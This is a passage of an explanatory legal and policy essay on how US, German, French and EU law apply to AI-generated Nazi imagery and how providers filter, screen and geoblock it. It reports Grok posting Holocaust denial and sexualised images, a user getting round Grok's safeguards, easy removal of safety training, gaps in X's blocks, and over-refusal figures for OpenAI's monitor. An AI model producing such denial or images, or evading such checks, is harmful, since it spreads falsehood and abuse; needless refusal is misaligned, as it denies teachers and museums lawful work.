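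Courts don't accept every such claim. On 5 August 2026, in Meta v. Bonta, a federal judge in California refused to block a state law that restricts addictive feeds for minors. According to *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, a law firm's note on Mondaq, he treated the recommendations as the speech of users. He compared the feeds to a mirror of each user's interests and contrasted them with the moral judgements in the platforms' written guidelines.

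If other courts follow him, a provider's written rule against praising Nazism should be fairly safe, because it expresses that kind of judgement. A provider that draws whatever users ask for would find it harder to claim the pictures as its own editorial work.

### Whether a generated picture is speech

When a person posts a generated picture, American courts can treat the post as that person's expression, much as they would a printed photograph. It is less clear whether the generator's output is speech before anyone posts it. That question matters most for laws aimed at providers, such as a ban on generating Nazi symbols.

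In 2025, a federal court considered whether a language model's output is speech in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia had sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide, which she blamed on its chatbots, and the company invoked the First Amendment. The court was "not prepared" at that early stage to hold that the output is speech, and the case settled without a final answer (Lyons, 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*).

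The main argument against protection is that a model doesn't mean anything by what it produces. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, conclude from this that a model's output isn't speech and that users have no First Amendment right to receive it.

Barthold instead relies on the audience's right to receive information, which the Supreme Court has often upheld and which he argues doesn't depend on the source. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), filed in the Garcia case, warns that without protection the government would have almost unlimited power over what AI systems may tell people and what people may create with them.

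A model's lack of intention seems to matter less for pictures than Atkinson and colleagues suggest, because the user can supply the intention, as a photographer does with a camera. A user who asks for a Nazi flag, rejects four versions and keeps the fifth has made several expressive choices before posting anything. The argument against protection is stronger when a system chooses its own subjects and publishes the results without human involvement. First Amendment law has no settled test for such output, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms*.

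The Seventh Circuit, which decided the Skokie case, has issued the most direct appellate ruling on privately held generated pictures. Prosecutors accuse Steven Anderegg of using Stable Diffusion, an image generator installed on his laptop, to make obscene pictures of children who don't exist and of sending some to a minor. A district court dismissed the charge of possessing them at home, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal on 25 August 2026. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the opinion, which follows Supreme Court precedents from 1969 and 2002. The judges were uneasy about how realistic such pictures have become but said only the Supreme Court could change the rule. The charges of producing, distributing and transferring the pictures remain.

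If the Constitution protects even those pictures at home, it surely protects an AI-generated swastika that stays on its maker's laptop. But the ruling depends heavily on the privacy of the home, so it doesn't establish that every AI-generated picture is speech.

Another pending case tests whether a state can require providers to stop their generators from producing certain images. Minnesota has banned companies from letting users create realistic images that add intimate body parts to a picture of an identifiable person. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the generator Grok Imagine, sued on 27 July 2026, calling the law a content-based ban on speech and on "the tools of visual expression".

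A district judge declined to suspend the law in September, finding that xAI had waited too long and hadn't shown irreparable harm, according to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*. On 2 October the regional federal appeals court put the law on hold during the company's appeal. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*, so it is unclear whether the judges regard the pictures as speech. In February the same court had left another Minnesota law in force during a challenge. That law restricts election deepfakes made without the consent of the person shown, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026).

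Even if Minnesota wins both cases, a state ban on generating swastikas would be harder to defend. The two existing laws protect identifiable people who didn't agree to appear in a picture. A picture of only a swastika flag depicts nobody, and the state would be banning it for the opinion it expresses.

Private lawsuits may influence providers sooner than any such ban. Tone cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. He argues that developers can't review every output, so broad liability would push them to block whole subjects. If he is right, a provider might refuse to draw a 1930s rally for an American teacher even though no American law forbids the picture.

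### The case for each approach

The German approach is most persuasive when an image shows only the symbol. A swastika on a wall contains no argument that a passer-by could answer. Jewish residents learn from it that somebody nearby admires the people who murdered their relatives, and other Nazis learn that they have company. A ban on public display removes that effect and restricts debate very little, since people can still argue in words for almost any policy. Germany also has a particular reason not to wait for imminent danger, because the Nazis used their symbols to build a mass movement long before they could take power. Officials can't simply add any emblem they dislike to the list of banned symbols, because the list depends on which organisations are listed or banned.

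Evidence from Skokie complicates the claim that symbol bans protect survivors. The village's own psychiatric expert testified that the march would have much the same effect without uniforms or swastikas, because what hurt people was the arrival of declared Nazis in a largely Jewish community. A symbol ban would therefore have prevented little of that harm.

The American argument depends on distrust of whoever gets to choose the forbidden views, not on finding any value in Nazism, which the Seventh Circuit called repugnant. One of the judges warned that an exception for these marchers would remain a precedent for later cases. Communist Hungary's one-sided use of the criminal law supports the warning. Even a democracy with independent courts makes doubtful choices, such as the Bavarian ruling on the caricature of the soldier and his mirror image.

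The American case for protecting these images is strongest for satire, comparisons and ambiguous signs, where a ban is likely to catch people who oppose Nazism. It is weaker for the swastika displayed on its own. For fabricated photographs of the camps, it depends on other people exposing the fake. The crowds in Chicago could see whom they were shouting down, but someone who comes across an invented picture of Auschwitz may not realize it is fake.

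## Who is responsible for a generated image, and under which country's law

Suppose a man in Leipzig opens a poster-making app and asks for a swastika flag above the words "Saturday, 2 pm, town hall". The app, run by a small German company, sends his request to an American provider, whose image generator draws the flag. The man then shares the poster on a social network. Prosecutors could look at the man, the American provider, the German company that resells its service, and the social network.

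No published German conviction seems to have depended on a picture of a banned symbol being AI-generated. This is weak evidence of how a court would treat such a picture, because a judge could convict someone over an AI-generated image of a banned flag without mentioning how it was made.

### The user and the production offence

When the man posts his poster, he uses a banned symbol in public, but he may have committed an offence earlier. Section 86a also contains a production offence, which covers anyone who makes, stocks, imports or exports content showing a banned symbol in order to distribute it or use it publicly, in Germany or abroad. An older version, which Stegbauer quotes in an English essay on the section, applied to "objects". The current version applies to "content", which Gesetze im Internet's *German Criminal Code* defines broadly enough to include a picture that someone transmits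 without storing it.

Generating a poster is making content in the ordinary sense of the word, and keeping a folder of finished posters for a campaign is stocking. In the case about T-shirts with the English words "Blood & Honour", the trial court found that a man was stocking them because he had them in his car to distribute later. (The conviction failed for a different reason, the translated slogan.)

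The import and export bans fit physical goods better than digital files. *Private individuals*, guidance from German customs (Zoll), describes the import ban as covering symbols embodied in objects, such as banners and insignia, and lists a matching export ban. A parcel of posters from a foreign print shop easily fits that description. It is less clear whether downloading a file from an American server is an import, but prosecutors would rarely need to argue the point against someone who also made the picture.

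All four acts count only if the person intends distribution or public use, so a picture made and kept for private use normally falls outside the ban. The wording of the request may be evidence of intent. Asking for "Saturday, 2 pm, town hall" on the picture, for example, suggests that it is meant to advertise an event. If the man had generated a flag without those details out of curiosity and decided a month later to post it, only the posting would have been illegal.

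Sharing a picture only with "friends" may not keep it private. In the BGH's *Beschluss 3 StR 88/14* (2014), two men had posed for a photograph giving the Hitler salute, and the defendant put it on both their Facebook profiles. Only their Facebook friends could see it, but one of the men had 844. The judges were sure that he knew most of them casually at best, so they ruled the use public.

Section 130 makes it an offence to pass certain hateful content, including Holocaust denial, to anyone under 18, even without a wider audience. David Beck, the Bavarian justice system's commissioner for hate speech, told a conference in 2024 that this can cover two teenagers who send each other unlawful memes (Seum and Rückert, 2025, *Erlanger Cybercrime Tag 2024*). A generated meme that denies the Holocaust could therefore be an offence in a chat between two classmates, whereas a Nazi swastika on its own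 probably wouldn't be.

### Whether the provider makes or uses the sign

German criminal law punishes people, and the company that provides an image model can usually be fined only if someone in charge of it has done wrong. A prosecutor would need to find a person at the provider who acted with intent. Under the criminal code, someone who doesn't know a fact that forms part of an offence lacks intent, and the provider's staff normally don't know that the Leipzig poster exists.

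Companies that offer image generators know that some users will ask for swastikas, but that general knowledge is probably not enough to make them criminally liable for helping those users under German law. German courts are reluctant to treat an ordinary business service as criminal help unless the supplier knows that the customer intends to commit a crime, or at least sees an obvious and very high risk of it. For example, a shop that sells kitchen knives is not an accomplice to a stabbing just because it knows that a few buyers will misuse them.

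A print shop is perhaps a better comparison than a knife seller, because the provider runs the machine for every order. A printer who reads a poster and prints 500 copies knowingly makes content for distribution. The provider comes closer to that printer's position if its monitor flags a request and a human reviewer lets it through. Managers would be in a still worse position if they saw that their generator attracted neo-Nazi customers and switched off the filters to keep them.

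Whether the provider "uses" or distributes the symbol depends on who sees the image. Returning a picture only to the person who requested it isn't public use, and it isn't obviously distribution either. Trips-Hebert reports that selling a single item counts as distribution only if the seller intends the buyer to pass it on to a larger group. But some services also show users' creations in a public gallery, where any visitor can see a swastika flag.

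A provider that has no filter for Nazi symbols is hard to prosecute for that omission. Germany's criminal code punishes a failure to act only if the person had a legal duty to prevent a particular result. In 2014 the BGH left open whether this rule can apply to offences of abstract danger such as section 86a, which require no particular result.

Thomas Goger, deputy head of Bavaria's central cybercrime office, told the same conference that a user's deliberate acts are easy to attribute, but that harmful effects nobody intended are harder, whether they were built into the technology or emerged later. He thought it was unclear how far a system's action can depart from a person's original idea before criminal law stops attributing it to that person. A simple example is a generator adding tiny SS runes to a collar, which the user and everyone at the provider may not have noticed.

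### Resellers and private copies

The German company behind the poster app is easier for German authorities to reach than its American supplier, because its staff act in Germany. Reselling isn't in itself an offence, and the company can rely on the same lack of knowledge as the provider. It loses some of that protection if it shapes the request, for example by offering a "party rally, 1936" template that adds the words "swastika banners" to whatever the customer types. In that case, the company has chosen the symbol. If the template is for posters that customers put up in public, its designers would struggle to claim they hadn't considered distribution.

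If the man runs a generator on his own computer, no reseller is involved, and the provider's role may have ended when it released the model. Goger pointed out that the authorities can tell a cloud company how to train its model and what to block, but have far fewer options once people run a model at home. Users can also remove the model's safety training with fairly modest effort. The remaining party is the user, whose liability for posting the picture is unchanged.

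Some providers argue that the user should be responsible even when the model runs in the cloud. On 3 January 2026 Elon Musk said that anyone who made illegal content with Grok, xAI's chatbot and image generator, would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In July xAI sued a user over illegal images, accusing him of getting round Grok's safeguards, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). *xAI d'Elon Musk, ne pouvant plus nier que Grok génère du contenu*, published by the French technology site Developpez, describes the suit as an attempt to present xAI as the supplier of a neutral tool. The images were sexual depictions of children, which are illegal in far more countries than Nazi symbols are. A judgment against the user wouldn't decide xAI's own liability to anyone else.

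On 23 November 2026, the American states of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the companies that develop Grok over sexualised images of people who hadn't consented. According to Libnanews' *Grok* (2026), the states accuse the companies of promising a safe tool and then building image generation into a social network where the results could spread. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

### Grok and Holocaust denial in France

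Grok itself can also post its answers publicly on X. In one widely shared French post, it falsely wrote that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection against typhus, not mass murder. It later posted that this was wrong and the earlier post had been deleted, according to WTOP News' *French prosecutors seek charges against Elon Musk and X* (2026), an Associated Press report.

Paris prosecutors were already investigating X over suspected manipulation of its algorithms. They added the Auschwitz post to the case and said they would examine how Grok works. Two French associations, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme and SOS Racisme, also announced criminal complaints, according to Keystone-ATS's *France*.

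Investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026, according to Clubic's *La justice française convoque Elon Musk, après une perquisition surprise* (2026). Prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, for 20 April, but neither came. Investigating judges then took over. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the prosecutor wants the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies (X.AI Holdings, X Corp and xAI) under formal investigation. This would make them formal suspects but wouldn't be a finding of guilt. In late August, Johanna Brousse, the head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, according to Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026).

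The allegations include complicity in denying crimes against humanity, but only through text. The allegations about images concern sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, so the investigation won't directly settle who is responsible for an image that denies the Holocaust. It could still matter a great deal for such images, because Grok could have attached a fabricated photograph to the same text.

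Complicity is hard to apply when a chatbot wrote the post, because an accomplice normally helps someone else commit an offence, and it isn't obvious who that other person would be. The prosecutors might point to the user who asked the question, or to whoever counts as the publisher of Grok's account. If the judges reject both, they would need some other way to connect the managers to the post.

### What the platform must do

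Once the Leipzig poster is online, the platform has duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU regulation that has applied in full since February 2024. Under the DSA, content is illegal if it breaks EU law or the law of a member state, so the poster is illegal content only because it breaks section 86a.

The main duties fall on *hosting services*, which store information that their users provide. A hosting service must let people report illegal content electronically. If a report is precise enough for a careful moderator to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination, the service counts as knowing about the content. It must then act quickly to remove the picture or block access to it, and tell the user why. If it doesn't act quickly, it can lose its exemption from liability. Member states can't impose a general duty to monitor everything that users upload.

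A moderator in Germany can recognise a bare swastika flag as illegal within seconds. The picture of the woman in the EU dress, which went through three courts, is much harder to judge, and a report about a picture like that might not give the platform knowledge in the legal sense. Pictures said to trivialise the Holocaust are harder still, because a moderator would also have to judge the danger to the public peace. The DSA therefore puts the most pressure on platforms over images that are easy to recognise as illegal.

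Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. In January 2026, it opened an investigation into how X had assessed and limited the risks of deploying Grok, according to Libnanews. Because the investigation targets X, the Commission can examine Grok's effects without first deciding what kind of service Grok is.

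It is hard to say whether an image generator is a hosting service at all. It resembles one in that the user provides the request, and perhaps an example picture, and the service may store the result in the user's account. But the model supplies almost every detail of the finished picture, whereas a user who uploads a holiday photograph provides all of it. The EU's Court of Justice has also refused the hosting exemption to services that play an active role in the content they store. On balance, the exemption seems a poor fit for generating images and a better one for a gallery where users choose to publish them.

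If a generator isn't a hosting service, its provider can't rely on the exemption. To convict the provider, a prosecutor would still have to prove the intent that section 86a or section 130(3) requires.

### Section 230

American platforms have much broader protection under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The section prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider". If a fabricated photograph defames a Holocaust survivor, the survivor can therefore usually sue the user who posted it, but not the platform.

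The survivor may have a better chance against the company whose model generated the image. Section 230 counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a content provider, and a generator that turns one sentence into a detailed scene seems to fit that description. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it wasn't meant to cover such output. The company can answer that the user chose the lie and the model carried out his instruction, as a word processor does. That argument is stronger if the user uploaded a real photograph of the survivor and described the false scene exactly than if he typed "make her look guilty" and left the rest to the model. American courts haven't settled whether Section 230 protects the company.

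Section 230 matters less for a picture of a plain swastika, because the First Amendment already protects most such pictures. Section 230 doesn't shield anyone from federal criminal charges, such as a charge over a threatening image, and it doesn't bind courts in Germany or France.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with labels and documentation. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to put machine-readable marks on generated pictures so that others can detect their origin. Amendments in 2026 gave providers more time for generators already on the market. A company that sells a generator under its own brand counts as a provider even if another company built the model, so the marking duty can also apply to the company behind the poster app.

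A separate duty applies to deepfakes, which are generated or altered pictures that resemble real people, places or events and would wrongly seem authentic. Viewers must be told that such pictures are generated or altered, so a publisher that uses a fabricated photograph of Auschwitz would have to disclose that it is generated. A more discreet notice is enough for obviously artistic or satirical works. The duty doesn't apply to people who generate pictures for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so it doesn't cover many of the users who post such images.

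Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose AI models, which can include large image generators, have also had to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Amendments that year postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, but an ordinary poster generator isn't in that category.

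Labelling an image as AI-generated doesn't change whether the symbol in it is legal. Displaying a swastika flag on a public page in Germany is still an offence when the image is correctly labelled, and a religious swastika breaks no symbol ban even if the label is missing.

### Swastikas from the Czech Republic

The Leipzig man acted in Germany, so German law applies to him. The 2014 BGH ruling also covered pictures uploaded from abroad. In April 2011 the defendant, then in the Czech Republic, set up a YouTube channel called "Arische Musikfraktion" ("Aryan Music Faction") and uploaded swastikas to it. The channel stayed up for at least three months, and at least two people in Germany viewed it. The regional court in Coburg convicted him, but the BGH acquitted him on this count.

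The judges agreed that he had used the symbols publicly, but section 86a applied only to acts in Germany. Under the code, an offence takes place where the offender acts or where a result that is part of the offence occurs. Section 86a is an offence of abstract danger, which requires no result, so the judges could consider only where the man had acted. They concluded that he had acted where he sat, regardless of where the server was or where people saw the pictures. They acknowledged that neo-Nazis might now cross the border just to upload swastikas, and left it to parliament to close the gap.

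In *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuches* (2016), the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, proposed extending the ban to acts abroad, but only for people whose lives were based in Germany. It argued that Germany needed a good reason to punish such acts abroad, because many countries do not treat the use of these symbols as a crime. The reason it gave was that people who live in Germany can fairly be expected to respect its constitutional order when they travel.

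Parliament extended the ban in an amending act of 30 November 2020 to anyone who uses or distributes a banned symbol abroad, if people in Germany can see it and the offender is a German national or has their livelihood in Germany. The table assumes that each person posts a plain swastika flag on a page that anyone in Germany can open.

| Who posts the flag | From where | Does section 86a apply? |
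|---|---|---|
| An American tourist | Berlin | Yes, because the act takes place in Germany |
| A German who lives in Leipzig | Prague | Yes |
| An American who lives and works in Munich | Prague | Yes, because of the livelihood in Germany |
| A German who emigrated to Texas | Texas | Yes, because of nationality; the 2016 draft would have left this out |
| An American who lives in Texas | Texas | No |

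Germany may be unable to punish the person even where the table has a "yes". The United States is very unlikely to extradite the emigrant for a post that the US Constitution protects, but the emigrant might still be prosecuted on a visit to Germany.

The amendment has a comparable rule for Holocaust denial, with the usual condition about the public peace. But it doesn't extend the production offence to acts abroad. If a German in Prague generates 50 swastika posters to put up in Leipzig but never does, the new rule doesn't cover making them. German law might still apply if the Czech Republic also punishes what he did.

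American engineers who run a generator from California are also outside the new rule, unless they are German or have their livelihood in Germany. But anyone who knowingly helps another person commit an offence in Germany counts as having acted there, even if they were abroad. An American provider's staff are therefore protected less by being abroad than by not knowing about the offence.

### Yahoo's auctions in France

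The idea of hiding content in one country while showing it in another goes back largely to a French dispute of 2000. Users of Yahoo's American auction site were selling Nazi flags, badges and uniforms. French law forbade displaying such items, and people in France could open the pages. A union of Jewish students and LICRA, a French league against racism and antisemitism, sued Yahoo in Paris.

Yahoo argued that the site was American and that, because it couldn't tell where its visitors were, it would have to remove the auctions worldwide, including for Americans who had a constitutional right to see them. In May 2000 the court still ordered Yahoo to make the auctions inaccessible from France. It then asked three experts whether that was possible. They estimated that Yahoo could recognise about 70% of users in France from their internet addresses, and about 90% if it also asked users to declare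 where they were.

The court thought this good enough. On 20 November 2000 it gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which the company would owe 100,000 francs for each day of delay. In January 2001 Yahoo banned most Nazi items from its auctions everywhere, though it denied that the order was the reason.

Yahoo also asked an American court to declare the French order unenforceable in the United States, and in November 2001 a federal judge in California did so, citing the First Amendment. In 2006 a federal appeals court threw out Yahoo's suit on procedural grounds without deciding whether an American court could enforce the order.

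The experts' method is now called *geoblocking*, which means withholding a function or a picture from users in a particular country. The French court accepted it despite an error rate of 10% to 30% and the possibility that users would lie about where they lived. The DSA similarly requires an authority that orders a service to act against illegal content to limit the order to the territory where it is strictly necessary. For a picture that breaks only Germany's symbol ban, that territory will usually be Germany, so the platform can hide the Leipzig poster there and leave it up in the United States.

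## Turning national law into rules for an image generator

A platform that already has a poster can hide it from users in Germany. The provider of an image generator has to act earlier, when it may have only a request and a rough idea of where the user is. It can apply a rule when it collects training pictures, when it trains the model on examples of requests, when a request arrives, when the picture is finished, and when it decides which countries get which functions.

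All five points come before the user publishes anything. But the German exceptions for teaching, art and reporting depend mostly on what the user does with the picture afterwards, as does the distinction between private and public use. A provider can check the picture for a banned sign or obvious opposition to Nazism, but it has to guess how the picture will be used.

### Removing pictures from the training data

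A provider that never wants its generator to draw a Nazi swastika can delete pictures of it before training. A program removes pictures if a classifier finds the sign in them or their captions mention it. Deletion is meant to keep the model from learning the sign, so the provider can't allow it for particular countries or purposes without retraining the model.

Deleting every image of a swastika from the training data also removes museum photographs and pictures of temple doors. The model may then be unable to draw a Hindu wedding invitation properly, or the crossed-out swastika that German law permits.

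OpenAI had a similar problem with pictures of women. For DALL·E 3, it relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures, which it said gave it more training pictures and made the model less biased against generating women. It also added narrower filters for categories such as hateful imagery, removing images of "some hate symbols".

A narrow filter for the Nazi swastika has to distinguish it from the religious one. OpenAI's filter may have caught only plain examples of a few signs, since Díaz and colleagues still considered such detection technically unfeasible that year. They also note that image classifiers trained mostly on Western pictures are less accurate on pictures from elsewhere. Such a classifier could therefore mistake a religious swastika on a temple door for a Nazi one.

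One proposal is to keep unwanted pictures in the training data but tag them, so that the model learns their content while its developers control whether it draws such content. Deleting the pictures is among the cheapest options, but it can badly distort the data. For example, filtering sexual content out of a large collection of captioned web pictures could remove nearly half the occurrences of some words for sexual identities.

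Deletion doesn't reliably keep the sign out, either. A user can describe a cross with four bent arms, or upload a picture of one and ask the generator to put it on a flag. OpenAI may rely on deletion less than it did. In describing the training data for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI mentions classifiers that reduce harmful material, such as sexual content involving minors, but doesn't mention hate symbols.

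### Training on permitted and refused requests

In ChatGPT, a chat model reads the request and decides whether to start the image generator. A provider can train that chat model on pairs of requests and correct responses. This can teach much finer distinctions than deletion can, because two examples can differ in a single respect. For example, the model can learn to have a swastika flag drawn "for a museum panel about 1936" but to refuse the same flag "to get people to our march".

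The Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) guidelines for how its models should behave, contains a similar pair. A user asks for an example of propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites and for an explanation of why it is harmful. The model may quote a 1930s leaflet if it explains what is wrong with the language, but quoting it without criticism breaks the rule.

This kind of training tends to make the model too cautious, as the wrongful refusals in OpenAI's 2025 tests suggest. OpenAI used machine-written conversations to score how well its system avoided refusing permitted requests. The chat model's refusals lowered that score from 0.889 to 0.821 for violent, abusive or hateful pictures, but only from 0.875 to 0.859 for erotic ones. One likely reason is that whether a picture is permitted depends more on context when the subject is violence or hate.

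### Labels for context and country

To teach a model national law, a provider would need to label each example with at least the sign, its context, the purpose and the legal result in each country.

| Label | Example | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Nazi swastika on a flag | A trained annotator who looks at the picture |
| Context | Neutral street scene from the 1930s | An annotator, though two may disagree |
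| Purpose | Museum panel | Only the user, in the request |
| Country | Germany: lawful for this purpose | Someone who knows German law |

Providers don't seem to have published what such labels cost. The country label is probably the most expensive. If a provider has two lawyers judge each of 10,000 examples for each of four countries, at three minutes a judgement, the work takes 4,000 hours, or more than two years for one person working full-time. Pairing each picture with five possible purposes raises the total to 20,000 hours. Cases like the EU dress would also take longer than three minutes.

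It would take less work to label each picture's sign, context and purpose once and write a separate rule for each country. If Switzerland passes its ban, the provider only has to add a Swiss rule, without relabelling 10,000 pictures. A screening model that judges pictures against a written policy could use such rules directly. But some of the labels already require legal judgement. An annotator who has to mark whether a caricature "obviously" opposes Nazism is answering the same question as the Bavarian judges, and may well agree with the court in Kiel instead.

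Labelling data for India may take more work than labelling it for Germany. Díaz and colleagues expect the analysis of training data to take more effort outside the West, because existing tools favour English and Western material. An annotator in Munich may also fail to recognise a Jain emblem.

### Screening the request

A provider can check the user's words, any uploaded picture, and what it knows about the account. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI uses a language model to check the request against its policies before the request reaches the image generator. OpenAI's monitor then considers the words and any uploaded picture together, since an edit can be harmful even when each looks innocent. For example, "Put this on his sleeve" is hard to judge without knowing that "this" is an SS badge and "he" is a neighbour.

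The user normally states a purpose only at this point, so a provider that wants to apply the social-adequacy clause has to do it here. The provider can also consider the user's age, as OpenAI does by applying stricter rules on extremist content to users it believes are under 18.

Screening the request fails when the words don't reveal what the picture will contain. For example, "My grandmother's street in Berlin, summer 1936" doesn't mention a symbol, but the generator may well add Nazi flags. Screening also fails when the user lies about the purpose. If the filter reacts to the word "swastika" alone, it blocks a request for a Diwali decoration with a swastika.

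### Screening the finished picture

A check on the finished picture can catch the flags on the grandmother's street. It is also the best place to apply the German exemption for obvious opposition, because that exemption depends on the content of the picture. If the user asked for a crossed-out swastika and the generator drew the bar too faintly, the check can reject the picture or have the generator try again.

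The monitor still can't determine where the picture will go, and it depends on classifiers that confuse the religious swastika with the Nazi one and miss coded signs. It also runs only after the provider has paid to generate the picture.

An image generator can often draw something harmless instead of blocking a request. In OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5, 87.7% of the prompts written to produce hateful pictures ended in an acceptable picture, compared with 82.7% for the previous version. The share that ended in a block fell from 16.9% to 11.9%. In both versions, a forbidden picture got through for 0.36% of the prompts. However, a harmless picture may not be what a legitimate user needs. If a teacher asks for a 1936 rally and gets one with blank flags, the picture is historically inaccurate.

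### Geoblocking

Geoblocking lets a provider apply different rules in different countries. The provider can estimate a user's location from their IP address, account details or payment card. Location alone doesn't show why a user wants an image, so a provider that blocks every Nazi swastika in Germany refuses museums as well as neo-Nazis.

The user's location also doesn't reliably predict where a picture will appear. An American can generate a swastika flag in Texas and post it while on holiday in Berlin, where section 86a applies. A German user can appear to be in Texas by routing the connection through a server there. Someone who runs a generator on their own computer avoids a location-based block.

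X has used geoblocking for Grok's pictures in another area of law. In January 2026 it faced a worldwide backlash because Grok was producing sexualised pictures of women and children. On 14 January its safety team announced that nobody, in any country, would be able to use the Grok account to edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. For new pictures of real people in such clothing, X said it now geoblocks "the ability of all users to generate images" only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", DW reports.

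According to Cyber Daily, X also restricted image creation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers, arguing that this would help it hold people accountable if they broke the law. Payment details may also be better evidence of a user's country than an internet address.

The measures had gaps at first. The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter pictures the following afternoon through another button on X, and reporters at The Verge could still undress people in pictures. X's announcement didn't mention the separate Grok website. A provider that geoblocks Nazi swastikas would likewise have to cover every app, website and reseller that offers the same model.

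The precedent is useful mainly because X accepted that one generator can follow different national rules. But X could block a fairly simple category of images, whereas a rule for Germany would have to allow some swastikas. To apply that rule, the provider would need to know the image's purpose as well as the country.

### What providers' own rules cover

OpenAI's March 2025 approach allows hateful symbols in educational or neutral contexts, and the company says it is more permissive than its earlier DALL·E policies. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports that the company planned to develop technical tools against misuse.

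The company's current general rules are less specific about symbols. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence" but name no symbols and set no rules for particular countries. The Model Spec adds two rules that neither users nor the developers of other apps can override:

- The model must not praise, endorse or aid extremist agendas that promote violence, though it may discuss them critically or factually.
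- It must not produce hateful content aimed at protected groups, though it may depict such content objectively in a critical, analytical or educational context.

OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, and the summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions no change to either rule.

These texts don't quite settle whether an image generator may produce a plain swastika flag when the user gives no reason for the request. The March 2025 rule seems to allow it as neutral. The Model Spec doesn't mention neutral contexts in its rule on hateful content, but a flag with no message may not count as content aimed at a protected group.

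OpenAI is stricter than German law about some research. A German researcher who wants 50 fake recruitment posters to test a detector might qualify for the law's research exemption. But the Model Spec has no "good cause" exception, so the model should refuse to create new forbidden material even for research that seems legitimate. OpenAI can make individual exceptions for approved partners, which helps a large institute more than a doctoral student.

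OpenAI relies partly on its users to comply with national law. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) reminds them that OpenAI's terms prohibit content that may violate the law, but it doesn't name a country. A user in Munich could therefore receive an image of a swastika flag that the image rule allows, then break both section 86a and OpenAI's terms by posting it. The Model Spec does allow for national rules. In ChatGPT, local adaptation may override the more important principles only if OpenAI needs it to comply with the law, and OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes of this kind.

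Other large providers have similar rules on hate. *Unified Usage Policy*, in which researchers merged the policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, describes their shared rule as a ban on content that promotes hate, harassment or violence against people because of attributes such as race or religion. xAI was much more permissive in early 2025, when Grok 3 had almost no restrictions on image generation, according to The Decoder.

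A ban on praise or promotion would be unconstitutional if it were an American law, and it is too narrow for Germany, where neutral display is also an offence. The rule probably suits a company that wants to serve teachers everywhere and avoid making propaganda, but the company will still produce pictures that some users can't lawfully post.

### Three designs compared

The table compares three designs on six requests, each made once in Germany, France, the United States and India, which gives 24 cases. The strict design refuses every hooked cross. The permissive design draws Nazi symbols unless the request or the picture praises Nazism. The country-specific design applies the permissive rule in the United States and India, but in Germany and France it draws a Nazi swastika only after the user states an exempt purpose. It always allows religious swastikas.

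These illustrative cases simplify the law. They assume that France punishes Holocaust denial, and that it also punishes the public display of Nazi emblems except in settings such as historical exhibitions. They assume that none of the uses is illegal in the United States or India, although India's laws against promoting hatred between communities could apply to some posts. They also assume that the classifiers make no mistakes. "Unlawful" refers to what the user does with the picture.

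| Request and later use | Unlawful in | One strict rule | One permissive rule | Rules by country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding invitation with a religious swastika; sent to guests | None of the four | Refused | Drawn | Drawn |
| Street with Nazi flags "for a museum panel"; shown in the museum | None of the four | Refused | Drawn | Drawn |
| Street with Nazi flags "for a museum panel"; posted as the background to a song | Germany, France | Refused | Drawn | Drawn |
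| Nazi flag, no reason given; posted publicly | Germany, France | Refused | Drawn | Refused in Germany and France |
| Nazi flag, no reason given; never leaves the user's computer | None of the four | Refused | Drawn | Refused in Germany and France |
| Prisoners by a pool at Auschwitz, no reason given; posted as proof that nobody was gassed | Germany, France | Drawn | Drawn | Drawn |
| **Lawful pictures refused (of 18)** | | 16 | 0 | 2 |
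| **Unlawful pictures produced (of 6)** | | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The strict rule refuses nearly everything lawful and still produces the Auschwitz picture, which contains no swastika. Rules by country prevent two of the unlawful posts that the permissive rule allows, but they also refuse two private pictures that nobody else would have seen. The permissive rule and the rules by country each make six mistakes, so the choice depends on which kind of mistake a provider considers worse. A provider worried about prosecution in Germany will probably prefer rules by country.

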